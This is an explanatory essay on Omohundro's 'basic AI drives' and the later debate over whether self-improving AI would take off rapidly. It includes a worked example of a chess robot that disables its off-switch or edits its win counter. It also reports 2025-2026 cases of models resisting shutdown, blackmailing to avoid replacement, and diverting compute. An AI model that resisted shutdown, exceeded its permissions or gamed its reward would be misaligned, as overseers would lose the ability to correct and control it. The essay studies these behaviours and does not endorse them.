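Omohundro, who spoke on 9 September 2007, the second day of the summit, thought that a science for predicting self-improving AI already existed. He acknowledged that someone who understands today's version of such a system may not understand the version it turns itself into, which might "go off in some completely wild direction". *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* identifies the science as the theory of rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. Economists sometimes call the agent in this theory Homo economicus. It is a poor model of human beings, who constantly break the theory's rules, but Omohundro argued that it would fit AI much better.

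Omohundro reasoned that a system able to improve itself will stop wasting resources, and that an agent that wastes none acts as if it were maximising a quantity called expected utility. Almost any such agent, whether its goal is money, world peace or winning at chess, will tend to do the same four things. The paper behind the talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), opens by asking whether the behaviour of self-improving systems will be predictable. Vinge had said it would not be, but Omohundro thought people could at least work out what such a system would tend towards.

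### Expected utility

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes a bet in which you win £10 if a fair coin lands heads and lose £4 if it lands tails. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3, which is roughly what you would gain per toss if you took the bet many times.

Expected utility makes two changes. It replaces money with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number saying how much an agent prefers it. It also replaces the true chances, which an agent seldom knows, with the agent's own degrees of belief:

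EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is an action and s is a possible state of the world. P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, and U(a, s) is the utility of the outcome if the agent takes action a in state s. The sum runs over all the states, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, given that October, Omohundro (2007) added that the agent then observes what happened and revises its beliefs.

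An AI could act as if it were maximising expected utility without having the formula anywhere in its code, just as a cricketer can catch a ball without solving the equations of its flight.

### Driving in circles

Omohundro argued that even an AI built quite differently would end up behaving like this, because any other behaviour is wasteful. He imagined someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, and who would therefore always rather be in another city.

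Suppose each trip costs $1. Each one looks like an improvement to the driver, who happily pays to go from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. After 100 rounds, the driver has spent $300 and is back at the start.

Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. Suppose an agent thinks a horse has a 60 per cent chance of winning a race and a 60 per cent chance of not winning. The agent will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the horse wins, and the same for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1, whether or not the horse wins. Omohundro relied on the theorem that an agent with no weaknesses of this sort must act as if it maximises expected utility.

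Animals have plenty of such weaknesses. Omohundro remembered a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for a rival and came back to attack it every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed the habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it only corrects mistakes in situations that actually arise. A self-improving AI could search its own design for mistakes it had not yet made, so Omohundro expected it to come much closer to perfect rationality than any animal has.

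### The four drives

Any task takes some matter, energy, space and time, and an agent with more of these can usually do the task better. Omohundro concluded that four subgoals, which he called drives, would serve almost any final goal.

The efficiency drive is a tendency to get more out of the same resources. If two programs share a fixed amount of memory, the system should keep moving memory to whichever program would speed up more, until a little extra would help both equally. Omohundro thought the same rule explained the sizes of the heart and lungs.

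The self-preservation drive follows from the formula. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on. It estimates a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off today, so the expected utility of doing nothing is 900. Disabling the switch would take the time of 20 games but remove the risk, for an expected utility of 980. The robot therefore disables the switch, although nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

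Omohundro did not think this was inevitable, and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". A designer could subtract 200 points for tampering with the switch, which lowers the value of tampering to 780, so the robot would leave the switch alone. But this fixed penalty fails when the owner is most likely to need the switch. If the robot starts behaving badly and estimates a 50 per cent chance of being shut down, doing nothing is worth only 500, and tampering is the better choice again.

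An agent also has reason to protect its goals. Speaking in 2008, Omohundro (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009) imagined an AI that loves books and meets an arsonist who wants to give it the goal of burning them. The AI should resist, because the change would be a disaster by its present standards. He allowed some exceptions. In one, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, an AI might deliberately make itself vengeful and let its rivals know, so that they would be afraid to attack it.

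Omohundro thought the acquisition drive, a tendency to gather more resources, was behind most of the frightening scenarios. He told the summit that somebody might build a chess machine and find that "the damn thing wants to build a spaceship", because most of the matter and energy in the universe is in space. His favorite was the creativity drive, a search for new ways to reach the goal, which he hoped might lead to music, love and poetry.

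Omohundro replaced Vinge's unknowable future with a forecast that would alarm anyone who had found comfort in not knowing. He predicted that without careful design the AI might act like "an obsessive paranoid sociopath". By 2008 he was warning that even a chess robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

But a forecast also gave people something to work on, since Omohundro said that designers could still choose the utility function. He compared them with the founders of the United States, who first decided what rights they wanted citizens to have and then wrote a constitution to secure them. He also warned that, like people granted a wish by a genie, designers might get exactly what they asked for and find that they did not want it. One of his examples was a chess robot that keeps its number of wins in an internal counter. If its designers tell it to maximize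 that number, it can change the counter directly instead of playing chess.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Omohundro could name these drives without predicting any particular thing an AI would do. In October 2008, Yudkowsky used chess to explain how this is possible. An amateur cannot predict every move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, because anyone who could do that could play the same moves and be at least as good as Kasparov. The amateur can still be almost certain that Kasparov will win.

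The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, puts numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Two equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, a lead of 400 to 0.91 and a lead of 800 to 0.99. The weaker player will usually find an opponent's moves harder to foresee as the gap widens, yet the result gets easier to predict. Vinge's argument had treated the two as if they went together.

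*Expected creative surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that expecting Kasparov to win at chess without being able to predict his moves is different from mere ignorance. Yudkowsky imagines writing down, for every position, how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast of the next move is the same against either opponent, but he expects to lose to Kasparov and to beat the computer easily. If Kasparov makes a move that looks absurd, Yudkowsky assumes he has missed something, whereas the same move by the computer is probably a blunder.

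Yudkowsky knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at it, but he doesn't know this about the computer. *Belief in intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He cannot guess a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, because the friend wants to get him there and knows the way. One reader commented that this was not strange, since anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

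Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, applied the chess example to Omohundro's drives to answer critics who said that superintelligent AI is inherently unpredictable, so nobody can say anything about what it will do. In their view, "the AI will gather resources" is a forecast like "Kasparov will win", since a huge number of plans would make it true. Some researchers have since tried to prove that people cannot predict superhuman AI, but a proof about its exact decisions would not rule out this kind of forecast.

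Chess is a limited comparison because its rules define winning, so everybody knows what a player wants. If nobody knows what an AI wants, "it will get what it wants" is hardly a forecast. Omohundro's drives were supposed to fill this gap by describing what an AI would do whatever its goal was, so the chess reply depends heavily on them.

The rules of chess are also fixed, and both players start with the same pieces. Kasparov might well lose to a good club player if he began without his queen, and the Elo formula does not account for such a handicap. Outside chess, opponents do not start equal, and a clever enough one may find actions that others did not know were possible. Finally, Elo ratings are calculated from the results of enormous numbers of games, and no such record exists for contests between people and superhuman AI.

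### What the theorem rules out

The economics in Omohundro's argument turned out to be its weakest part. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, even behaviour that isn't directed at a goal, so maximising one does not show that a system is pursuing a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his objection.

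The driver in California shows why. If the driver's utility is the number of times they have gone round the three cities, the $300 bought 100 enjoyable tours and nothing was wasted. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes how to reinterpret any agent's behaviour this way, by assigning it a utility function that ranks everything it actually did above every other possible history. By this method even a stone maximises expected utility, if its utility function ranks lying still highest. Bales likewise concludes that we learn nothing about how an AI will behave from knowing that it will act as if it maximises expected utility.

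Defenders reply that this trick uses utility functions nobody would build. According to the comment on Shah's argument, the argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the more modest claim that the arguments show a pressure towards pursuing goals, even if they do not prove that every AI will do so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent cares about the state the world ends up in. This is reasonable for a chess robot, since its owner wants it to win games and does not care which way it moves its arm.

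Once a defender makes that assumption, however, the theorem adds little to the argument. Omohundro (2016) shows this without meaning to in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess will play none after somebody turns it off, so it should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic, although members of his audiences had stood up "red in the face" to shout at him. The argument uses no economics and requires only a robot with a lasting goal and some understanding of what the switch does.

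This short version is much easier to defend than Omohundro's original version from 2007, but it applies only to AI that already has a lasting goal. Omohundro had claimed that self-improvement would turn every kind of AI into a rational economic agent, whatever its initial design.

### Whether AI would stop wasting resources

An AI also might not bother to remove every inconsistency. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member is consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, like the driver. Plenty of companies with boards like this survive in very competitive markets.

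Inconsistent preferences survive because they do no harm until somebody exploits them, and that person must know what the preferences are and have something to trade. Real swindlers generally prefer to lie. An AI that wanted to avoid being cheated might do better to study the stock market than to make its preferences consistent.

Perfect consistency also requires a great deal of computation. If an AI describes the world with just 50 yes-or-no facts, there are more than a million billion possible states, and no computer can work through all the combinations of facts that matter in real life. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) still bases its argument on a system that maximises expected utility, but Omohundro accepted that real systems could only approximate this.

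The argument for the theorem also has a gap. The theorem requires preferences to meet four conditions, and economists can show that breaking any of three exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. They cannot show this for the fourth, called continuity. An agent breaks continuity if, for instance, it refuses to accept any risk of a particular disaster, however small. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of the disaster. That may be a bad bargain, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return.

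Bales concludes that we should not expect AI to be immune to every such trick. He still finds it plausible that competition and training will push AI closer to maximising expected utility than it would otherwise be, especially in situations it meets often. Armstrong and colleagues were likewise nearly certain that the drives could emerge but less sure that they generally would, because many people turn down money and power and make no effort to become more rational.

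### From goals to drives

Benson-Tilsen and Soares used a toy universe to test what follows if an AI has a definite goal and pursues it rationally. The universe is made of regions, each containing a row of bits. The agent's goal is for as many bits as possible to be 1 in certain regions. Changing a bit uses one unit of energy, and the agent gets a unit by burning a bit, which permanently destroys it.

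In a simple example, there are two regions of four bits each. The agent's own region contains four 0s, and its score is the number of 1s there. People live in the other region, which doesn't count toward the score. If the agent leaves the people alone, the best it can do is burn two of its own bits and use the energy to turn the other two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in the people's region, it can turn all four of its own into 1s, for a score of 4. The agent isn't hostile to the people, but it destroys their region because that gives the higher score.

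Making the agent care about the second region does not protect the people there, because the agent then sets the bits to suit its own preferences, which may differ from theirs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also used the model to examine whether a powerful AI would trade with people. They concluded that it would, but only as long as trade gained it more than force would.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. He assumed that nobody knows what a superintelligent agent wants, treated its desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and asked which choices it would be more likely to make. He found a bias towards keeping its desires as they are, as Omohundro had predicted. He also found biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping more options open. But he found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

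Gallow explains that something can be useful to have but not worth getting. Being a billionaire would help him with most of his projects, but he does not try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because only the final state counts in the toy universe, so the agent loses nothing by spending time gathering energy, while in the milk example time is what matters. Omohundro had noticed this when he said that the chess machine would be especially likely to seek a spaceship if it looked very far ahead. The drive to acquire resources that he described therefore seems strongest for an AI with a large, open-ended goal and easy ways of taking things, and weak or absent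 for one with a small task. Gallow also acknowledges that random desires are an odd assumption about machines that companies train for particular jobs, so his odds are not a forecast for any actual AI.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Omohundro was describing systems that contain formal models of themselves and can rewrite every part of their own programs. He said in October 2007 that none existed yet, though he knew of at least five groups working on them. The leading models of 2026 are mostly large neural networks that learned from text and from feedback on their answers, and nobody writes a utility function into them. The same model can play a pirate in one conversation and a careful accountant in the next, so it is doubtful that it has a single stable goal to protect. But companies also have these models work on tasks for hours at a time, and during a task a model has something like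 a goal.

Some AI models have behaved much like the chess robot. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to complete a task, in some cases after being told to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind examined one example and attributed it to confusion about which instruction took priority, because the model complied once they made this clear. Palisade's further tests suggested that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour in general but did not always stop it.

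The same year, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported on tests of 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Models from every developer at least sometimes did something harmful, such as blackmail, when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. Anthropic had seen no such case in real use.

Evidence on acquiring resources is harder to interpret. Around the start of 2026, a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an AI agent had diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during its training, without being asked. This resembles the acquisition drive, but the mining did not help with the agent's task, and Omohundro's argument explains only why an AI would take resources that serve its goal.

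These cases are good evidence that an AI can resist shutdown without being designed to, but weak evidence that almost every advanced AI will, since the models usually behaved well and small changes in wording made a large difference. Tests may also make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might act out the stories of rebellious robots that are common in its training data.

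Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for developers counteracting it, which makes the evidence even harder to weigh. If a model lets people switch it off, he can say that its developers counteracted the drive, and developers do train their models to accept human oversight. A fair test would compare models with and without that training.

Even an AI with all four drives might improve itself slowly if each improvement was harder to find than the last. At the summit, Omohundro quoted Good's paragraph about the intelligence explosion and said only that nobody knew for sure when it might happen. Others were already arguing about whether it would happen at all.

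## The dispute over whether self-improvement would run away, 2006 to 2008

Since the 1950s, researchers had been trying to write programs that improve themselves, but all of those programs had stopped improving at a disappointing level. Between 2006 and 2008, several people argued about whether this was due to a general law or only to the limits of those programs.

### The exchange over Kurzweil's book

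The journal Artificial Intelligence published one of these arguments. In *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, McDermott (2006) attacked the reasoning in *The Singularity Is Near*. Drew McDermott was a Yale computer scientist who had mocked his own field's inflated claims since the 1970s. Proulx (2007), summarising the exchange, lists three of his criticisms: Kurzweil had not proved that a Singularity was coming, scanning a brain would not mean understanding it, and it was unrealistic to expect machines to increase their abilities without limit. Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's director of research, replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (Goertzel, 2007). He found McDermott's case "wanting", though he conceded some of the criticism of Kurzweil's confidence.

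McDermott's demand for proof was too strict, because nobody can prove that a future technology will arrive. Goertzel thought forecasters should lay out a range of specific scenarios, and his own list included steady progress and a dead end. But Kurzweil had invited the demand by writing as if his curves were conclusive. Goertzel agreed that Kurzweil was too confident and wanted him to give a range of dates. McDermott therefore has the stronger argument on this point, at least against Kurzweil's date of 2045.

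McDermott was right that copying a brain from scans would not explain how it works, just as someone can copy a recording of a Hungarian speech without understanding it. But in Kurzweil's plan, researchers would study the working copy before they built self-improving AI. They could pause it, rerun the same moment a thousand times, or switch off one neuron and see what changed, which nobody can do with a living brain. The two arguments are about equally strong. Developers of today's AI models can read every number inside them but can explain only part of what the models do, which supports McDermott. But they built the models without that understanding, so his objection matters less than it seemed to.

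Goertzel also proposed a route to AI that needed no brain scan, in which virtual talking parrots in the online world Second Life would learn language from the thousands of people they met. Chatbots later learned language from the words of millions of people, but mostly from written text rather than conversation.

McDermott's objection to growth "without limit" is correct, but an intelligence explosion does not have to be infinite. In 2012 McDermott returned to the question with an argument based on a conjecture in computer science, P ≠ NP, which says that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for instance, but the time needed to solve one seems to grow explosively as the grid gets bigger. McDermott argued that if P ≠ NP, no method could go on producing more and more intelligent machines. His definition required each new machine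 to quickly solve every problem in one of these hard families up to a certain size, with that size increasing from one machine to the next.

In a chapter written with Anna Salamon, Muehlhauser (2012) replied that P probably differs from NP, but that an explosion requires only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. A delivery company, for example, can beat all its rivals without finding the shortest possible route. McDermott accepted this rebuttal. Goertzel's side was right about limits, although neither he nor McDermott had shown how quickly improvements would come.

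### The bootstrap fallacy

The American computer scientist John Storrs Hall examined the record of failure more closely in *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007), published the day before the San Francisco summit opened. He reported that many AI researchers dismissed the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy", after the joke about lifting yourself off the ground by pulling on your own boots.

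The proposal for the field's founding conference, held at Dartmouth College in 1956, listed self-improvement among seven topics to study. In 1950, Alan Turing had estimated that 60 programmers might write an intelligent program by hand in 50 years, and had suggested that it would be faster to write a program like a child's mind and teach it. Hall remarked that the field then spent 50 years writing programs by hand and ended up with almost everything except the ability to learn and grow.

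Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to open-ended learning. AM, from the mid-1970s, started with about a hundred simple ideas, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It arrived at numbers, multiplication and primes, and then at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. After that it found little of interest. Lenat decided that AM needed new rules of thumb, so he built Eurisko, which could change its rules as well. Eurisko designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982, but its progress also stalled. One of its rules earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

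Lenat and a colleague later attributed AM's early success to the way it stored ideas as short programs in Lisp, a language so close to mathematics that a small change to one program often produced another sensible idea. As the ideas got more complicated, the programs got longer, and most changes to them produced nonsense.

This is a real case of self-improvement with falling returns. The returns fell because AM searched almost blindly, and the number of possible changes grew much faster than the number of good ones. The language models of 2026 have largely overcome the obstacle that stopped AM, because they have learned from enormous amounts of code which changes are likely to make sense, but they may still meet another obstacle.

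Hall set out two further arguments for the sceptics. One is that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee, however long they work at it. People also learn fastest as children and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. No known mind improves itself at an ever faster rate, so Hall thought that anyone who believed in such a mind should explain how it would work. It is fair to put the burden of proof on believers, but the lack of a precedent doesn't show that such a mind is impossible, since no known animal had built a computer before people did.

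The other argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations over others. Every learner needs one, because any set of observations fits many rules. Most people expect 16 to follow 2, 4 and 8, but the rule n² − n + 2 produces the same three numbers and then 14. Strong preferences let a learner learn quickly if they suit the problem but leave it stuck if they don't, while a learner with weak preferences is flexible but too slow to be useful. By this reasoning, any learner good enough to use must be limited in what it can learn.

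### Evolution, people and science

Hall used "universality" to mean the ability to keep improving without limit, and he thought the case for it was better than the case against. Nobody had built a machine with this ability, but nobody had built a factory that could copy itself either, and living cells copy themselves.

He argued that evolution faces the same problem as AM, because the number of possible changes to a design grows as the design gets more complicated. Evolution should therefore have stalled at single-celled life. Since it produced whales and people, there must be some way to keep the search manageable, and programmers might find it. The argument is good evidence against a fixed ceiling but poor evidence for an explosion, because evolution took about two billion years to get from the first cells to complex ones.

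Hall also asked why humans had done so much better than similar animals. Chimpanzees share nearly all our genes, but about as many humans are born every eight hours as there are chimpanzees alive. Neanderthals had brains about 10 per cent larger than ours and, on the evidence Hall used, kept much the same technology for 100,000 years. They disappeared from Europe within about 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival. Hall thought only a general, unlimited ability to learn could explain such a difference.

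But progress later sped up enormously while human brains got no faster, as Hanson had told Vinge in 1998. The main changes were in how many people there were, how well they could share ideas, and how much they had inherited from earlier generations. This suggests that human success came more from groups than from anything special about the individual brain.

That fits the argument Hall found most compelling, which is about the scientific community. Individual scientists forget, age and become set in their ways, but the community outlives them, and its members have different biases, so somebody may be right even when most are wrong. Alfred Wegener, for example, proposed that continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea for decades. Hall saw no upper limit on what science could learn in the long run. He reasoned that if engineers can build one machine with human-level intelligence,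 they can build a community of them, so "the universality hypothesis is true".

A few centuries of science are weak evidence that progress is unlimited. Even if learning never has to stop, it can still slow down.

### How fast a community would improve

Hall concluded that self-improvement would not run away as soon as AI reached human level. He suggested that the average person might fall just short of universality, since only about 1 per cent of people become scientists or engineers. Engineers would have to raise AI to the level of a research scientist and then assemble a community of such machines before self-improvement could compound without limit.

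He expected each stage to take time. He estimated that only the ten or so largest supercomputers in 2007 could run a human-level AI, and their owners had other uses for them. The first versions of the software would be slow and full of mistakes. He predicted that early human-level AIs "will be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because programming was one of the least developed parts of AI.

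In 2008 Hall added an economic argument in a workshop paper, "Engineering Utopia", and posted the analysis the next year as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. He estimated that 30,000 Americans worked in cognitive science and related fields, and assumed that together they improved AI at the rate of Moore's law, which he put at about 60 per cent a year. Each researcher therefore contributed about 0.002 per cent. A single human-level AI working on itself would contribute no more, so it would need about 35,000 years to double its ability. Hall thought it should instead get a job as an accountant and buy new hardware with its salary. It could also learn to make chips, but buying them would still be better because chip makers such as Intel would be improving too.

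Hall concluded that many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular, because they "assume hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". He was right about a lone machine with the ability of one person. His criticism doesn't apply to Good's argument, because Good openly began with a machine that was already better than everyone at everything. One reader of the post objected that a machine with only a human's computing power would still have a far better memory and be far faster at arithmetic. Those advantages would help, but they would have to help enormously to matter against 30,000 rivals.

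Hall then worked out what he considered the fastest possible case. He imagined 30,000 researchers who build an AI that can do their jobs, run 30,000 copies of it, and give up their salaries to pay for the computers. Under Moore's law, the same money buys more computing each year, and Hall assumed that the software would improve at the same rate. On his figures, the total effort multiplies by about 3.3 every year, so after a decade the machines do the work of about 5 billion researchers.

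Five billion researchers would have outnumbered the adults alive when Hall wrote, and progress on that scale would easily count as explosive by Good's standard, even though Hall's was supposed to be the cautious view. His upper bound allows a takeoff in ten years, though he had a good argument against one in a single night.

It is also not really an upper bound. If each researcher adds 0.002 percentage points to the yearly rate of improvement, then doubling the number of researchers should double the rate, from 60 to 120 per cent. Hall kept the rate fixed while the number of researchers grew more than 160,000-fold. If the rate rises in proportion instead, growth follows the p = 2 curve of the simple growth model and becomes infinite in about 20 months. That result is no more believable, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers. The two results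 differ because they assume different returns to research, which Hall had not measured.

### Tyler's reply

Tim Tyler, who answered Hall in a video talk, liked his conclusions better than his arguments. Hall had assumed that a machine that had to earn its own income could spare only about 10 per cent of it for self-improvement. Tyler pointed out that 10 per cent of a very large income is still a very large research budget. He also thought that Hall underrated copying. Every human scientist takes decades to train, but once a machine scientist has been trained, its owner can copy it as soon as there is a computer to run the copy on. Enthusiasts could answer the point about secretaries and truck drivers by saying that the takeoff had not started yet.

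That last reply makes the theory harder to refute but less useful, because if takeoff starts only when progress speeds up, no delay can count against the theory. Tyler raised the same problem by asking when anyone should start timing the takeoff. He expected the first self-improving system to be a company, with people and machines working together. Google already used its own products to improve its products, and that process had no obvious starting point. Machines would take over the work gradually, and by the time people dropped out, automated "code wizards" would already be writing most of the code. Tyler therefore expected very rapid progress without a sudden jump.

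He also expected people to slow down if progress became frightening, for example by insisting on reviewing the code. The obvious objection, which Vinge had raised in 1993, is that a competitor might not wait for the review.

### Faster minds or stranger ones

Hall also used his idea of universality to answer the claim that superhuman AI would be unknowable. He argued that if people can learn anything that any other universal learner can, then machines may be faster and have larger memories, but they will differ from people only in degree. "We do not know what wonders they will discover", he wrote, but "we can learn."

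Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, gave a similar answer a year later in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He doubted that people would understand future AI no better than dogs understand people. Very simple computing devices cannot do everything that more complicated ones can, but above a fairly low threshold, every computer can imitate every other, though perhaps very slowly. No one has found a higher threshold. If minds work the same way, a person could understand history after the Singularity "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

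This is a better reply to Vinge than Hanson's general point about language, because it rests on a proven result about computers. But the result concerns what a machine can do with unlimited time and memory, which people don't have. Someone with a pencil and enough paper could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and still have no idea why it moved the bishop. Hall's version has another weakness, because he had just suggested that the average person might fall short of universality. In that case, science as a whole could learn what the machines discover, but most people would have to accept its findings on trust.

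Both men were also talking about understanding discoveries after machines have made them, whereas Vinge's stronger claim was that nobody could foresee them. Even understanding them afterwards may take a long time. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was 17 million lines long, which would take about 590 days to read at one line a second, eight hours a day.

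### The predictions in 2026

Hall got the order of jobs wrong. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, while people still drive nearly all the world's trucks. Programming turned out to suit AI very well because the internet holds vast amounts of code to learn from, and a computer can test a new program in seconds and reject it without hurting anyone. A self-driving truck encounters rare situations on the road, and its mistakes can kill people.

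This failed prediction weakens one part of Hall's case for a slow takeoff, which relied on a long period when AI would be as clever as an ordinary person but no use for building better AI. Instead, AI became useful for building AI before it could do many ordinary jobs. The failure does not affect his claim that runaway improvement needs a whole community of researchers, and companies now run large teams of AI agents, which is roughly what he had in mind. He was also right about trade. No solitary machine has outgrown the rest of the economy, and most AI laboratories still buy their chips from specialists, though Google designs its own. As Tyler had predicted, his code wizards arrived while people were still in charge of the laboratories.

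Aaronson thought human-level AI was much further away. In 2008 he wrote that, if forced to guess, he would say it was "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises. Some of his reasons were about how to spend his time. For example, other people were already worrying about the Singularity. His main reason was that researchers could not yet answer far easier questions that they would probably have to answer first. He compared building AI to settling whether P equals NP, a problem he also avoided because it was too far beyond anything he knew how to solve.

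Yudkowsky replied under the essay that Aaronson was confusing his own ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. When powered flight was five years off, he wrote, it still looked fifty years off or impossible. Wilbur Wright's experience supports this. He recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. But Yudkowsky was arguing that nobody could tell when AI would arrive, which gave no reason to expect it soon and also counted against Kurzweil's dates.

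In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Aaronson admitted that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation and that he himself had been wrong. He recalled that sceptics twenty years earlier used to say a superintelligence would not burst out of some hacker's basement without warning, and that people could start to panic when AI agents escaped containment or solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He thought both had now happened. So the sceptics he described were right to expect warnings, but wrong to think they were far off.

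Aaronson then changed his mind about how far off a proof of P ≠ NP was. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. The next day OpenAI released a proof about multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The school method takes about n³ steps, and the new proof shows that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. To prove this, the AI had to rule out every faster method, including those nobody has thought of, and Aaronson had never expected that to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. He added that the week was very much how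 he would have imagined the beginning of an AI singularity.

His feeling is not a proof, and nobody had produced one by early December. If an AI produces one, the proof will confirm the premise of McDermott's 2012 argument, that some problems stay hard for every computer. It will also be a good example of why that premise does not keep machines from outdoing people.

McDermott, Hall and Aaronson all expected understanding to come before advanced AI. McDermott thought a copied brain would be of little help without it, Hall imagined programmers slowly turning a theory of the mind into software, and Aaronson was waiting for answers to easier questions. But engineers trained large networks on text and got abilities they could not fully explain. That undermines the sceptics' reasons for expecting a long wait for AI, though AI that arrives early may still improve itself slowly.

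The successes in mathematics are better evidence about self-improvement than the missed dates, but people disagree about how much those successes prove. thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He noted that a week before the proof, forecasters had still expected it in 2035. Understanding AI wrote that the result might foreshadow faster progress in AI, but that such ability might not extend far beyond subjects like mathematics and coding. Much depends on how much time and money the tests take. A laboratory can find out in minutes whether a program runs faster, but it may need weeks and millions of dollars to learn whether a new training method works on its largest models.

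## Arguments and measurements on runaway self-improvement, 2008 to 2026

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on a blog about how self-improving AI would spread. Yudkowsky thought one system might improve so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson expected many firms and countries to share in the growth, as they had after the industrial revolution. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is a sound effect for a sudden takeoff.

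Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors for millions to develop tools for making better tools. It plans to keep the best ones secret and go on improving them until it can undercut most industries at once. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often improve one another for a while, but he counted no more than three cases in history where this had substantially raised the world's economic growth rate.

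Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

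Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough, because better document-editing software did not improve the team's brains, whereas an AI could improve its own mind. He considered the human brain a closer precedent. It had grown about fivefold in five million years, but an AI might spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by taking over badly defended computers. He also doubted that many lesser minds could keep up with one much better mind, since four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person.

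He added that a gradual takeoff would be a strange coincidence. He expected that once AI did its own research, progress would either peter out or explode, because people could keep up only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. But in the growth model with exponent p, gradual growth does not require an exact rate. With p = 0.5, for example, capability keeps growing without exploding, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

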